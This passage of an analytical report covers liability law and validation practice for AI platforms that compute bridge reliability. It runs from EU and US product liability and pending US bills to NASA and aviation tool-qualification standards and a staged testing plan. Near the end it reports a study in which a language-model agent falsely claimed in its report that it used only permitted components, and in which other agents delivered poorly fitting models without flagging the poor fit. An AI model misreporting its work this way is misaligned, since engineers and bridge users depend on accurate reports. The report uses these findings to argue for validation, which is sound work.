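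The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's survey, reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania have adopted theirs and that twelve other countries have drafts. LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025) lists the same three countries as of August 2026 and finds differences between the national texts, including on compensation for non-material harm such as pain. If a country misses the deadline, the driver generally can't use the directive itself against a private company and would have to sue under the existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

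### Whether a wrong β comes from a defective product

Article 4 of the European Union's directive includes software in the definition of a product. According to the preamble, this holds whether the software runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, so a platform that engineers use through a browser counts. Information doesn't count as a product.

The platform maker could use that exception to argue that β = 2.91 is just advice, for an engineer to accept or reject. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours. A reader who did so had a toxic reaction, but the court ruled that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The driver has a good reply, which is that the newspaper worked as a newspaper, whereas the load tool calculated wrongly. The preamble also recognises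 that software can cause damage "through its execution".

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take into account any failure to prevent it. The preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm, and a platform sold to find weak bridges is similar. But missing one weakness doesn't prove a defect. A damage detector can miss some damage, as the one tested on Z24 data did, and still work as its maker described. A court would then have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect more. The driver's case is easier with the load tool, because nobody would accept a program that underestimates the weight of every lorry by 10%.

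Warnings don't fully protect the maker either, because according to the preamble, they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The instruction that an engineer must verify every result would still be relevant, since a court considers the product's instructions and intended users.

### Who can claim, and from whom

Only natural persons can claim under Article 5, although an insurer that has paid the driver can take over the driver's claim. Article 6 covers death, injury and damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes. The driver can therefore claim for medical costs, lost income and the car, even if the driver also used it for work, but the haulage company cannot claim for its lorry.

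The bridge owner is usually a company or a public body, and neither can claim under the directive. Even an individual owner couldn't claim for the bridge, because it is professional property. The lost tolls don't qualify on their own, because the preamble excludes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury or damage to the claimant's property. Article 6 leaves other national laws in place, so the owner can still sue for breach of contract, subject to the caps.

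Article 8 makes both the platform maker and the component's manufacturer liable for a defective component, such as the load tool, that the platform maker integrated into its product. The tool has to be within the platform *manufacturer's control*, which means that the platform maker installed it or agreed to its use. Presenting another company's tool as part of the platform counts as agreement, but merely offering an interface through which customers can connect their own tools does not.

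How the wrong β arose therefore determines who is liable. The table applies Articles 2, 8 and 11 to some variations on the case.

| Cause of the wrong β | Platform maker | Maker of the load tool |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the load tool's code | Liable | Liable |
| Planner gives a sound tool the wrong units | Liable | Not liable, because the tool isn't defective |
| Platform maker specified a wrong correction factor | Liable | Has a defence if the error comes from those instructions |
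| Owner connects a faulty tool without the platform maker's agreement | Probably not liable | Liable if the tool is itself a product |
| Faulty tool comes from a non-commercial open-source project | Liable | Exempt |
| Owner's sensors read 10% low | Liable only if a safe platform should have caught it | Probably not liable |

The open-source exemption depends on how the developers supply the software as well as on its licence. A university group that publishes a load tool for free is normally exempt, but a company that charges for the same tool isn't. If the platform maker builds the free tool into a commercial product, only the platform maker is liable to the driver.

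An outside supplier's language model can also be a component, so the supplier could be liable if the model itself was defective. If the platform maker is based outside the EU, the driver can also claim from its importer or authorised representative.

Article 4 also treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. An engineering consultant that connects a language model to several solvers and uses the result on paid work could therefore be liable as a platform maker. If it only uses a platform it bought, it provides a service, and the driver would have to sue it under national negligence law.

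### How the driver proves the case

The driver must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which would be nearly impossible without the companies' files. Under Article 9, once the driver has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the makers to disclose the evidence they have. According to the preamble, they may also have to compile new documents from their existing data. The court can protect trade secrets, but a company can't use them as a blanket reason to withhold evidence.

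If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. The same applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, including a rule that it must keep logs. A maker that has kept no provenance record may therefore find it harder to defend itself.

Article 10 also helps in technically complex cases. If the driver faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, they only need to show that it is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and the driver wouldn't have to explain how the AI works. A test in which the result for a lorry of known weight is 10% too light could show that a defect is likely. The owner's written rule about β = 2.5 would then support the causal link, because it suggests that a correct result would have led to traffic restrictions.

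The companies can still rebut these presumptions, and it is uncertain how easily courts will apply them. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's new Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

One defence in Article 11 applies if the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect, whatever the tool maker itself knew. The tool maker couldn't use this defence for a 10% error in vehicle weights, which a static scale would expose. The defence might be more likely to succeed for a neural network that failed on a rare combination of loads. Countries may remove it for certain kinds of product.

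### How the companies share the bill

If both makers are liable, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the driver can collect the full amount from either. This protects the driver if one maker is bankrupt. The maker that pays can try to recover a share from the other under national law.

A platform maker can agree by contract not to recover compensation from a tool maker that is a microenterprise or small enterprise, which in EU law means fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. This makes it easier for small firms to sell tools, but it leaves the platform maker paying for a mistake that the tool maker was better placed to find. A platform maker would be wise to test the tool before signing such a waiver.

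No contract can limit what the companies owe the driver. Under Article 13, they also owe no less when somebody else contributed to the harm, so the platform maker can't reduce what it owes by proving that a careful engineer would have weighed some lorries. It can only ask a national court to make the engineer pay a share.

The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, unless the driver has already sued. A bridge lasts much longer than that. A driver hurt in the eleventh year would have no claim under the directive unless a substantial modification had restarted the ten-year period.

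### The written agreement under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act doesn't give the driver a claim for compensation, but it can force tool makers to share information that would prevent the accident or help explain it. The current text of Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers to specify "by written agreement" the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*).

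The text, amended in 2026 by the Digital Omnibus, covers suppliers of AI models, tools, services, components and processes. For the bridge platform, that would include the suppliers of the language model and the load tool. The agreement could require the tool maker to disclose its validation results and the range of vehicles it had tested, although the Act doesn't list these items. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models aren't, even if their models are open-source.

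Under another amended passage, a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, such as an engineering firm, takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must tell the company about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. The original provider can avoid these two obligations by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A language-model company that doesn't want to support safety-critical uses could put such a statement in its terms.

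All this matters only if a bridge-monitoring platform is high-risk, which is unclear. The Act's Annex III lists AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. A platform that automatically closes a road bridge when it detects damage fits that description well. One that writes reports for an engineer who plans repairs fits less well, because it helps maintain the bridge rather than manage traffic. However, the Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people, and missing a weakness in a bridge clearly can. Railways aren't on the list, so a platform for a railway bridge is even less likely to qualify under it. The other route to high-risk status is through the EU product laws listed in Annex I, which include those on lifts and cableways but not the one on construction products.

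Platform makers have time to sign agreements with their suppliers before the duties for high-risk systems apply. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I. The directive gives platform makers a reason to sign, since it already makes them liable for their suppliers' components.

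### Negligence and product liability in the United States

US states have their own liability laws, but most apply similar principles. An engineer is negligent if they fail to use the care that a reasonably competent engineer would use in the same circumstances. A wrong β doesn't prove negligence by itself. The driver would usually need another engineer to testify that a competent professional would have checked the traffic loads. The licensing boards' guidance on AI could support that testimony, although failing to follow the guidance wouldn't automatically make the engineer liable to the driver.

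The driver could also sue the platform maker or tool maker for negligence, perhaps because it never tested the program against known vehicle weights. The owner may not be able to, because many states have an *economic loss rule*, which stops a business from using negligence or product liability to recover purely financial losses that it could have covered in its contract. The caps would then limit what the owner could recover.

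US product liability law treats component makers more leniently than the EU directive does. Under the *component-parts doctrine* in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a component's maker is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm. The maker of a sound component is liable only if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made that product defective. The faulty load tool meets the first test. If the planner supplied a sound finite-element solver with the wrong supports, the solver's maker would normally not be liable unless its own staff had helped to design how the planner used the solver.

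The driver must first persuade the court that the software is a product, which is less certain under US law than under EU law. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court ruled that the book's ideas weren't a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to give the result it was designed for. A reliability platform is much more like a chart than an encyclopedia, but an engineer has more time than a pilot to question the result.

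In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas in its output. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction.

### What Congress might change

The Trump administration has favoured existing liability law over new AI safety rules. Legal experts quoted in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) doubt that existing law is strong enough, and few precedents show whether the developer or the user of an AI agent should pay for the harm it causes.

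The bills before Congress would answer that question very differently. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The AI LEAD Act, in the text on congress.wiki, is more demanding for someone who alleges a defective design. They would generally have to prove that the developer could have reduced the risk with "a reasonable alternative design". In the bridge case, that design might be a platform that compares its traffic model with lorries of known weight.

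The RISE Act would instead protect developers that publish details such as their training data and evaluation methods. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, professionals who use the AI would keep their existing duties to clients. If the Act covered the bridge platform, the engineer could become the main target for a claim. The engineer would have more information to judge the platform, but the driver might have fewer companies to sue.

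The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes safety requirements for frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models), with civil penalties for violations.

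The liability rule would fit an agent that breaks into another company's computers better than one that reports a wrong β. In the bridge case the mistake is in the load tool, which isn't a frontier model. Even if the planner had caused the error by misreading the units, a court would have to decide whether giving an engineer a wrong number is an action "against" a driver who later crosses the bridge.

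### Who could pay for the bridge accident

The injured driver has the clearest claim in the EU, where they can sue both makers. In the US, the engineer is easier to sue than the makers, because nobody disputes that engineers owe a duty of care, but the makers can argue that their software is not a product. In both places, the owner relies mostly on its contracts.

| Legal basis | Who could owe the driver | Who could owe the owner | What courts have not settled |
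|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and licences | Usually nobody | Platform maker, up to the cap, and the engineer's firm | Whether caps hold when an AI platform gives an unsafe result |
| EU product liability directive | Platform maker and tool maker, each for the full amount | Nobody | Whether β is mere information, and how accurate a monitoring platform must be |
| EU AI Act, Article 25(4) | Nobody directly, though a breach of the Act's safety rules can help prove a defect | Nobody directly | Whether bridge monitoring is high-risk |
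| US negligence law | Engineer, and any maker or owner that was careless | The engineer's firm or a maker, unless the economic loss rule applies | How thoroughly an engineer must check a platform's result |
| US product liability law | Platform maker, and the tool maker if the tool itself is defective | Usually nobody for purely financial loss | Whether engineering software is a product |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Possibly the language model's developer, if the model caused the error | Possibly the same developer | Everything, since it isn't law |

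## What must be validated before engineers rely on a platform

Liability rules determine who pays after a bridge fails. To prevent failures, engineers have to find out how wrong a platform's answers can be before relying on it. They have to test each tool, then the data and model for the specific bridge, and then the whole chain.

### How accurate a tool has to be

Nobody can validate a tool for every purpose. ASME V&V 10, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for solid mechanics, therefore ties validation to a model's intended use. The same finite-element model may predict a bridge's sag well but the stress at a weld poorly.

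NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) turns this idea into a procedure. NASA wrote the first version partly in response to the investigation into the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after a piece of foam had damaged its wing. During the flight, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, although the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in Crater's test data. Crater predicted deep damage to the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted the prediction because the program had overestimated damage before.

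Under the current version, a project team first records what the model is for and which decision it will inform. The team rates how much the decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be, then sets the accuracy the model must reach. Tests against reality establish the model's domain of validity. Before each new use, somebody has to check that the use falls within that domain. If it doesn't, the results must carry a warning that explains which limit the user exceeded, by how much, and the likely effect. ASME V&V 40, a standard for medical devices, follows a similar sequence and, according to a NASA handbook (2026), adapts several of NASA's concepts.

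Suppose β = 2.91 is the only evidence about a bridge's safety. On NASA's scales, the model's influence is "controlling", the highest of five levels, and a possible death is a "catastrophic" consequence. This puts the model in the red zone, where the full standard should clearly apply. Some test data from the bridge itself would lower the influence to "minor" and move the model into the yellow zone, where managers decide whether to apply the standard. More evidence can't move it into the green zone, because somebody could still die.

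The accuracy needed depends on the decision. In the earlier reliability example, suppose the owner restricts traffic when β falls below 2.5. The true β is 2.5 if the true load is about 6.6% above the load model's estimate, so a load model accurate to within 10% isn't good enough. The tools' combined errors also have to stay within this margin. If the true load is 5% higher than estimated and the true strength 5% lower, β is 2.26. If both errors are 3%, β is 2.52, just above the limit.

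NASA's standard grades validation from 0 to 4. At level 2, the main outputs agree with data from a sufficiently similar system. Level 3 requires data from the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires agreement for all outputs over the full operating range. The standard sets no minimum level, but it requires the team to choose one in advance and report any shortfall. For commercial software, the team has to assess both the package and the model built with it, because the long record of a package like Ansys is not evidence that the bridge model an operator uploads is right.

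A neural network trained on solver results must be compared with the solver, and the solver's model must be compared with the bridge. As NASA explains in the handbook, such a network takes on all the original model's assumptions and adds its own limitations. NASA also asks whether the training data cover abnormal conditions, and whether they are so clean that the network can't handle noisy real inputs.

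SHM-Agents makes validation harder because, as Bao and colleagues describe, it trains its fatigue and sensor-fault networks when an operator sets it up for a bridge. Each installation therefore has new networks that the platform maker can't have validated in advance, so somebody has to test them on site.

### Testing damage detectors and load sensors

One accuracy figure isn't enough for a damage detector, because large damage is easier to find than small damage. Aircraft inspectors measure a *probability of detection* curve instead. They examine specimens with cracks of known lengths, record which ones the method finds, and fit a curve to the results. One common form is

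P(a) = 1/(1 + (a₅₀/a)^k),

where P is the chance of finding a crack of length a, a₅₀ is the length that the method finds half the time, and k controls how steeply the curve rises. If a₅₀ is 40 mm and k is 4, the method finds 90% of cracks that are 69 mm long. If a crack becomes dangerous at 60 mm, however, the method finds only 84% of cracks of that length. The engineer would then need a better detector or regular inspections as well.

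Inspectors usually want 90% detection with 95% confidence. Twenty-nine cracked specimens are enough if the method finds every crack, because a method with a 90% detection rate would find 29 cracks in a row only 4.7% of the time. But no bridge owner has 29 damaged bridges, and 29 recordings from one damaged bridge aren't independent tests.

A detector's maker could instead add the calculated effects of damage to real recordings from a healthy bridge. The damaged and undamaged examples would then contain the same weather and sensor noise, unlike those in the KW51 test described earlier. The calculated effects could still be wrong, so tests on bridges awaiting demolition are still needed. The maker should also count false alarms over at least a year, because a detector that works in June may raise false alarms throughout January.

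Engineers calibrate load sensors by driving lorries of known weight over them at normal speed. If individual readings scatter around the true weight with a standard deviation of 10%, the average of n passes is uncertain by about 1.96 × 10%/√n at 95% confidence. Ten passes leave an uncertainty of 6%, which would use up almost the whole 6.6% margin in the example. Reducing it to 2% takes 96 passes. The tests should include several lorries, since their suspensions differ. The owner also has to repeat the tests because sensors drift, and a drift of 2% a year reaches an allowance of 3% in 18 months.

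### When other industries trust software without checking its output

Aviation, industrial control and nuclear power have rules for deciding when engineers can trust a program. Engineers can either check every result or test the program so thoroughly that they don't have to.

In aviation, DO-330 sets out how to qualify software tools. According to Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aircraft software, a tool needs qualification if it automates a required task and nobody verifies its output. The *tool qualification level* (TQL) runs from 1, the strictest, to 5. For the most critical software, a tool needs TQL-1 if its output becomes part of the software and could therefore introduce an error. A tool that can only miss an error needs TQL-4 if developers use it to cut back on other checks, and TQL-5 otherwise. The aircraft software standard DO-178C, quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool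 qualification for aerospace applications*, requires qualification to provide confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process the tool replaces.

AdaCore, another software supplier, notes that DO-330 is also meant for use outside aviation. If its levels were applied to bridges, the level for a damage detector would depend on how the owner uses it. The closest match would be TQL-5 if the owner adds the detector to the normal inspections, and TQL-4 if the owner cancels inspections because of it.

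IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts supporting tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, can't affect the finished safety system. A T2 tool tests or checks the system, so it might miss a fault but can't create one. A T3 tool produces output that contributes to the system's code or data. Developers have to assess how much they rely on a T2 or T3 tool and how it might fail. For a T3 tool, they also need evidence that it meets its specification.

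US nuclear engineers follow the rule most relevant to structural analysis. The nuclear quality standard NQA-1, as given in EFCOG's *Safety Software QA Program Review Checklist*, requires engineers to verify a program in advance or verify its results each time. EPRI's *Plant Engineering* (2013), a guideline from the US electricity industry's research institute, explains how to do this for commercial software. An engineer can check each result by hand, with a comparable proven program or against measurements. To rely on the program alone, the engineer must "dedicate" it, which involves these steps:

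1. State what the program does for safety.
2. List the ways in which it could fail.
3. Choose properties that would show it won't fail in those ways, and set a pass mark for each.
4. Test the program, audit the supplier or examine the program's past performance.
5. Document the results.

The engineer may then use the program only for the approved types of calculation and ranges of input. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed this approach in Regulatory Guide 1.231, which it announced in *Acceptance of Commercial-Grade Design and Analysis Computer Programs for Nuclear Power Plants* (2016). *Regulatory Guide 1.231* (Jackson, 2017) lists finite-element and seismic analysis among the uses it covers.

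No regulator has applied these schemes to a bridge platform, so the table shows the closest match, assuming the platform's β is the only basis for keeping a bridge open.

| Scheme | Solver | Planner | If engineers independently check every β |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-330 | TQL-1, because a wrong output goes straight into the decision | TQL-1, for the same reason | Neither needs qualification |
| IEC 61508 | T3 | T3, or part of the safety system itself if it closes the bridge automatically | The class stays the same, but the developer relies on the tool less |
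| US nuclear rules | Safety-related, and engineers can dedicate it for stated types of structure | Safety-related, but very hard to dedicate | Neither needs dedication |

The schemes put the planner and the solver in similar classes, but the solver is much more likely to pass. An engineer can specify which elements, materials and loads a solver must handle, whereas a planner accepts any request in ordinary language and can produce different plans from the same request. Qualification under DO-330 also requires a specification of the tool's intended behaviour, and controls to ensure that developers use the qualified version. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that looks for software errors, warns that each release may need requalification if it changes what the tool can do. The supplier of a hosted language model might release several such updates a year.

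Engineers can qualify a simple program that checks a complicated tool's output, instead of qualifying the tool itself. In a study for NASA, Wagner and Cofer investigated this approach for tools that prove properties of software. The tool writes out its proof, and a small separate program checks each step, so only the small program needs qualification. Song and colleagues' verifier for MOOSE input files could serve as the checker on an engineering platform. Engineers could qualify the verifier, confirm the specification themselves and let any language model write the input file.

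### Testing the whole platform

Even if every tool passes validation, the chain can fail because of a wrong unit conversion, an old model file or a badly worded command. In the handbook, NASA recommends applying its standard to each model and then to the linked whole, with tests of the connections between models. In one of the handbook's examples, a thermal model calculates a telescope's temperatures, a structural model uses them to calculate how the telescope bends, and an optical model uses both results to calculate the image. The temperatures must be mapped to the correct points in both later models.

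Testers can check a bridge platform against problems whose answers they already know. They can start with structures that have textbook solutions, then create an artificial bridge. They choose its stiffness, strength and traffic, calculate what its sensors would read, add noise, and give the platform only those readings and the usual documents. Because they chose the bridge's properties, they can calculate the correct reliability index, β. They should generate the readings with a different solver from the platform's, because if both use the same simplified model, its errors will cancel and the test will be too easy.

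**Injected faults.** Testers should also break the tools on purpose, as in the fault-injection studies described earlier. They could convert tonnes to short tons, remove the heaviest 10% of vehicles or return β from a previous request. For each fault, they should decide beforehand which check ought to catch it. For example, the lorry calibration should catch a fault that makes all vehicles 10% too light. Some runs should contain no faults, so that testers can measure how often the platform raises a false alarm.

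Testers have to send the same request several times and require every attempt to succeed, as the Pass³ metric does. Some variation between runs is harmless. If a tool estimates a failure probability of 0.18% from 100,000 random samples, the reliability index β will typically vary by about 0.02. If it varies by 0.2, the planner has probably changed the method or the inputs.

The platform should refuse a request outside a tool's domain of validity, or attach the kind of warning that NASA requires. Testers can try requests just inside and just outside each limit. Checking each input separately will miss some unsupported combinations. For example, a network's training data may include 60-tonne lorries and temperatures of −10°C, but no 60-tonne lorry at −10°C.

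**Uncertainty.** NASA requires a report to give the uncertainty in numbers or words, or to state clearly that no estimate is available. Reporting only "β = 2.91" would not meet this requirement. In the reliability example, suppose the average load and strength are each uncertain by 5%, expressed as a standard deviation. The 95% range for β is then about 2.0 to 3.8, so β could be above or below 2.5. With uncertainties of 2%, the range is about 2.6 to 3.3, entirely above 2.5. Testers also have to check a platform's ranges against known answers. If it gives 95% ranges, about 95% of those answers should fall inside them. Half of the dimensions fell outside the bracket agents' ±15% margins.

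When the language model changes, the platform maker has to repeat the tests of the whole chain, but the solver's own validation still holds. A new tool needs its own validation and a new test of the chain, because the old tool's error might have been cancelling another error. SHM-Agents also uses a second OpenAI model, text-embedding-ada-002, to help search the bridge's documents. Replacing that model could change which inspection report the planner reads, so it should trigger a retest too. Changes to the bridge also matter, because a new road surface, for example, adds weight that an old finite-element model leaves out.

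A supplier may change a hosted model without the engineer noticing. To limit the damage, the engineer could send the platform a fixed set of requests with known answers before and after each batch of real ones. If the platform failed the second check, the engineer would have to recheck the batch. This adapts an example from EPRI's guideline, in which a manufacturer that can't measure every part it makes may need to check its cutting tools before and after each production run.

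### How many tests are enough

Suppose a platform gives a wrong answer with probability p. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough passes to make this chance 5% or less, so

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

For p = 5%, this gives 58.4, so 59 tests without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 5%. For p = 1%, the number is 299, as in the earlier GKN example. When no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for using AI in safety-critical work, cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper on how to interpret zero failures.

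| Failures that the plan allows | Tests for a rate below 5% | Tests for a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |

Testers must choose the 59 test requests before they start. If they keep testing until they get 59 passes in a row, the result doesn't support the claim. If a test fails and the maker fixes the fault, the testers need new requests, because the maker has seen the old ones.

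The tests must also be independent and resemble real work. Sending one request 59 times shows only how consistently the platform handles that request. Suppose testers write 12 problems and word each one five ways. If the platform always handles all five wordings alike, 60 passes count as only 12 independent passes, and the failure rate could still be as high as 22%. Similarly, passing 299 tests on simple beams would be poor evidence that the platform can handle a cable-stayed bridge.

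A failure rate of 1% may still be too high. An engineer who sends 100 requests to a platform with that rate has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Testers should also count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a platform that refuses everything would give no wrong answers.

### Models that match the data and are still wrong

In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) tested what a client learns by checking a delivered model against measurements. They gave 16 language models descriptions and measurements of up to five systems and asked for a simulation of each in Modelica, a language for modelling physical systems. The systems were a mass on a spring, a sled with friction, a motor with a flywheel, a battery-driven drive train and a real switching magnet. The data for the first four came from simulations with added noise.

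A model passed only if its total error was at most √2 times the measurement noise. Total error is √(noise² + model error²), so this threshold accepts a model whose own error is no larger than the noise. The models also had to use components from Modelica's standard library.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all four simulated tasks in every attempt, so the best language models can do this work. But one weaker model produced a drive train that matched all the measurements but created energy. In 20 seconds, its motor took in 31.4 kJ of electrical energy and put out 59.2 kJ of mechanical energy.

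In a permanent-magnet motor, the same constant k determines both the voltage from rotation (v = kω, where ω is the speed) and the torque (τ = ki, where i is the current). The library has a component that uses k in both equations, but the language model built the motor from separate parts and fitted two constants, 0.614 for the voltage and 1.158 for the torque. Their ratio, 1.885, is also the ratio of energy out to energy in.

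The measurements couldn't expose the mistake because they covered only battery current and output speed, which don't change if the battery voltage, resistance, inductance and voltage constant are all too low by the same factor. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, but comparing the motor's electrical and mechanical power reveals the error. The model's battery also broke the library rule, although its report stated that the model used only permitted components. With a permitted battery, the model would have passed every test except the energy check.

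This was the only one of 68 motor models to fail that check. A simpler and more common failure was to deliver a model that missed the threshold even on the data the agent had used to fit it. The nine language models that reached the noise level at least once made 138 attempts at the simulated tasks and failed 58 of them, including 39 in this way. The task gave the noise level, so the agent could have found the problem by dividing one number by another. In 23 of the 39 cases, the agent's report mentioned a poor fit or a limitation of the model.

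The original instructions gave the noise but not the threshold. Frochte and Schmidt then repeated three combinations of language model and task that had often failed in this way. With the threshold stated, 13 of 24 attempts succeeded, compared with none of nine under the original instructions. None of the new reports described a fit above the threshold as close to the noise. The improvement would probably be smaller elsewhere, because they chose combinations that had failed before. Stating the threshold still takes little effort, and a bridge owner could include the required accuracy for sag, strain and frequency in every request.

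They also changed the simulated devices, for example by increasing a mass by half, and made the same change in the delivered models. All 39 models that had passed on the spring and motor tasks stayed within the threshold. Only six of the 19 that had passed on the sled task did, because the original data had left the sled's friction uncertain.

A damaged bridge is also a changed device. In the earlier example with two weights and two springs, stiffnesses of 4 and 1 gave the same frequencies as stiffnesses of 2 and 2. If damage halves the stiffness of the spring at the wall, the first model predicts a 12% fall in the lower frequency and the second predicts a 24% fall. An engineer who had validated both models only on the undamaged structure could not tell which prediction to believe. Adding a known weight to the real structure could help the engineer choose between them, since the two models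 would generally predict different changes in frequency.

### A staged plan for a bridge reliability platform

The plan below assumes that an owner wants to use β to decide whether to restrict traffic. The percentage limits suit the earlier example, where errors of 3% in both load and strength leave β just above 2.5, so another bridge would need its own.

| Stage | Evidence | Who supplies it | Result that stops use |
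|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the use | The decision, the limit for β, the allowed errors and the range of loads and damage | Owner and responsible engineer | Nobody can state how accurate β must be |
| 2. Test each tool | Solver benchmarks, comparisons of neural networks with solver runs, detection curves and false-alarm rates | Tool makers, and the platform maker for networks trained on site | A tool has no accuracy figure, or the bridge is outside its domain of validity |
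| 3. Check this bridge's data and model | Lorry calibration, material tests and a load test whose results the platform predicts in advance | Owner, under the engineer's supervision | Vehicle weights are off by more than 3%, or the measured sag differs from the prediction by more than the allowed error |
| 4. Test the whole platform | 299 new requests with known answers, plus injected faults, repeated runs and requests it should refuse | Platform maker, with an independent tester who chooses the requests | One silent error large enough to change the decision, or a missed fault that a check should have caught |
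| 5. Run it alongside normal practice | A year of results next to the engineer's usual assessments | Engineer | An unexplained difference that would change the decision |
| 6. Use it within the tested limits | Provenance records, regular recalibration and fixed test requests | Platform maker and owner | A change to the language model, a tool, a sensor or the bridge without retesting |

The published version of SHM-Agents would stop at stage 2, because Bao and colleagues give no accuracy figures for its traffic and fatigue networks. They may have unpublished figures, and the plan would give an owner a reason to ask for them. Passing all six stages would show which parts of a result still need a separate check, but the engineer would remain in responsible charge.

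Computing is a small part of the cost. At the bracket test's rate of about $1 and 22 minutes per job, 299 runs would cost about $300 and take 110 hours. Reference answers are much more expensive. If each takes an engineer four hours, 299 would take almost 1,200 hours, about two-thirds of a working year. The platform maker can spread that cost over many customers, but each owner has to pay for calibration, a load test and the year of parallel use.

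For a single bridge, checking every result may take less work than the full plan. Suppose an independent check of β takes three days of work and the full plan takes 200. The plan saves time only after 67 results, which would take 67 years for an owner who calculates β once a year. A national road agency with thousands of bridges could reach that number in weeks, as long as the bridges are similar enough to share most of the evidence.

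Another objection is that language models change faster than anyone can complete such a plan, so the model in stage 4 might be obsolete before the year in stage 5 is over. The stages limit this problem because a new model mainly requires repeating stage 4, and the reference answers can be reused if the maker hasn't seen them. An owner could also run an open model on its own computers and decide when to replace it.

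### Validation without a known answer

The most serious objection is that the correct answer is rarely known for a real bridge. Nobody can observe a failure probability of 0.18% on one bridge. If the bridge stands for 50 years, β = 2.91 could have been right or badly wrong.

Engineers can still test most of what goes into β, including the reliability calculation, which they can check on problems with exact solutions. Predictions that the platform makes before a load test are the most useful, because nobody could have adjusted the model to fit the results.

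Frochte and Schmidt's study faced a similar problem, since no simulation could reproduce every movement of the switching magnet. They chose nine measurable features, such as closing times and speeds, and set a tolerance for each. The person who built the magnet also read seven of the simulation models without knowing which language model had produced each one. Two of them behaved almost identically, but the builder judged that only one could be adapted to a new design, because its dimensions matched real parts. A bridge engineer could review a finite-element model in the same way and ask whether each stiffness belongs to a real beam, bearing or cable.

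Strength is still the hardest part to check, because a load test with ordinary lorries doesn't show what load would break the bridge. Tests to failure on condemned bridges and full-size parts help, as they did after Sleipner, but every bridge differs from those tested, so the strength estimate needs a wide margin. If that margin puts the lower end of the range for β below 2.5, engineers can't use the platform to justify keeping the bridge fully open, even if the platform has passed every other test.
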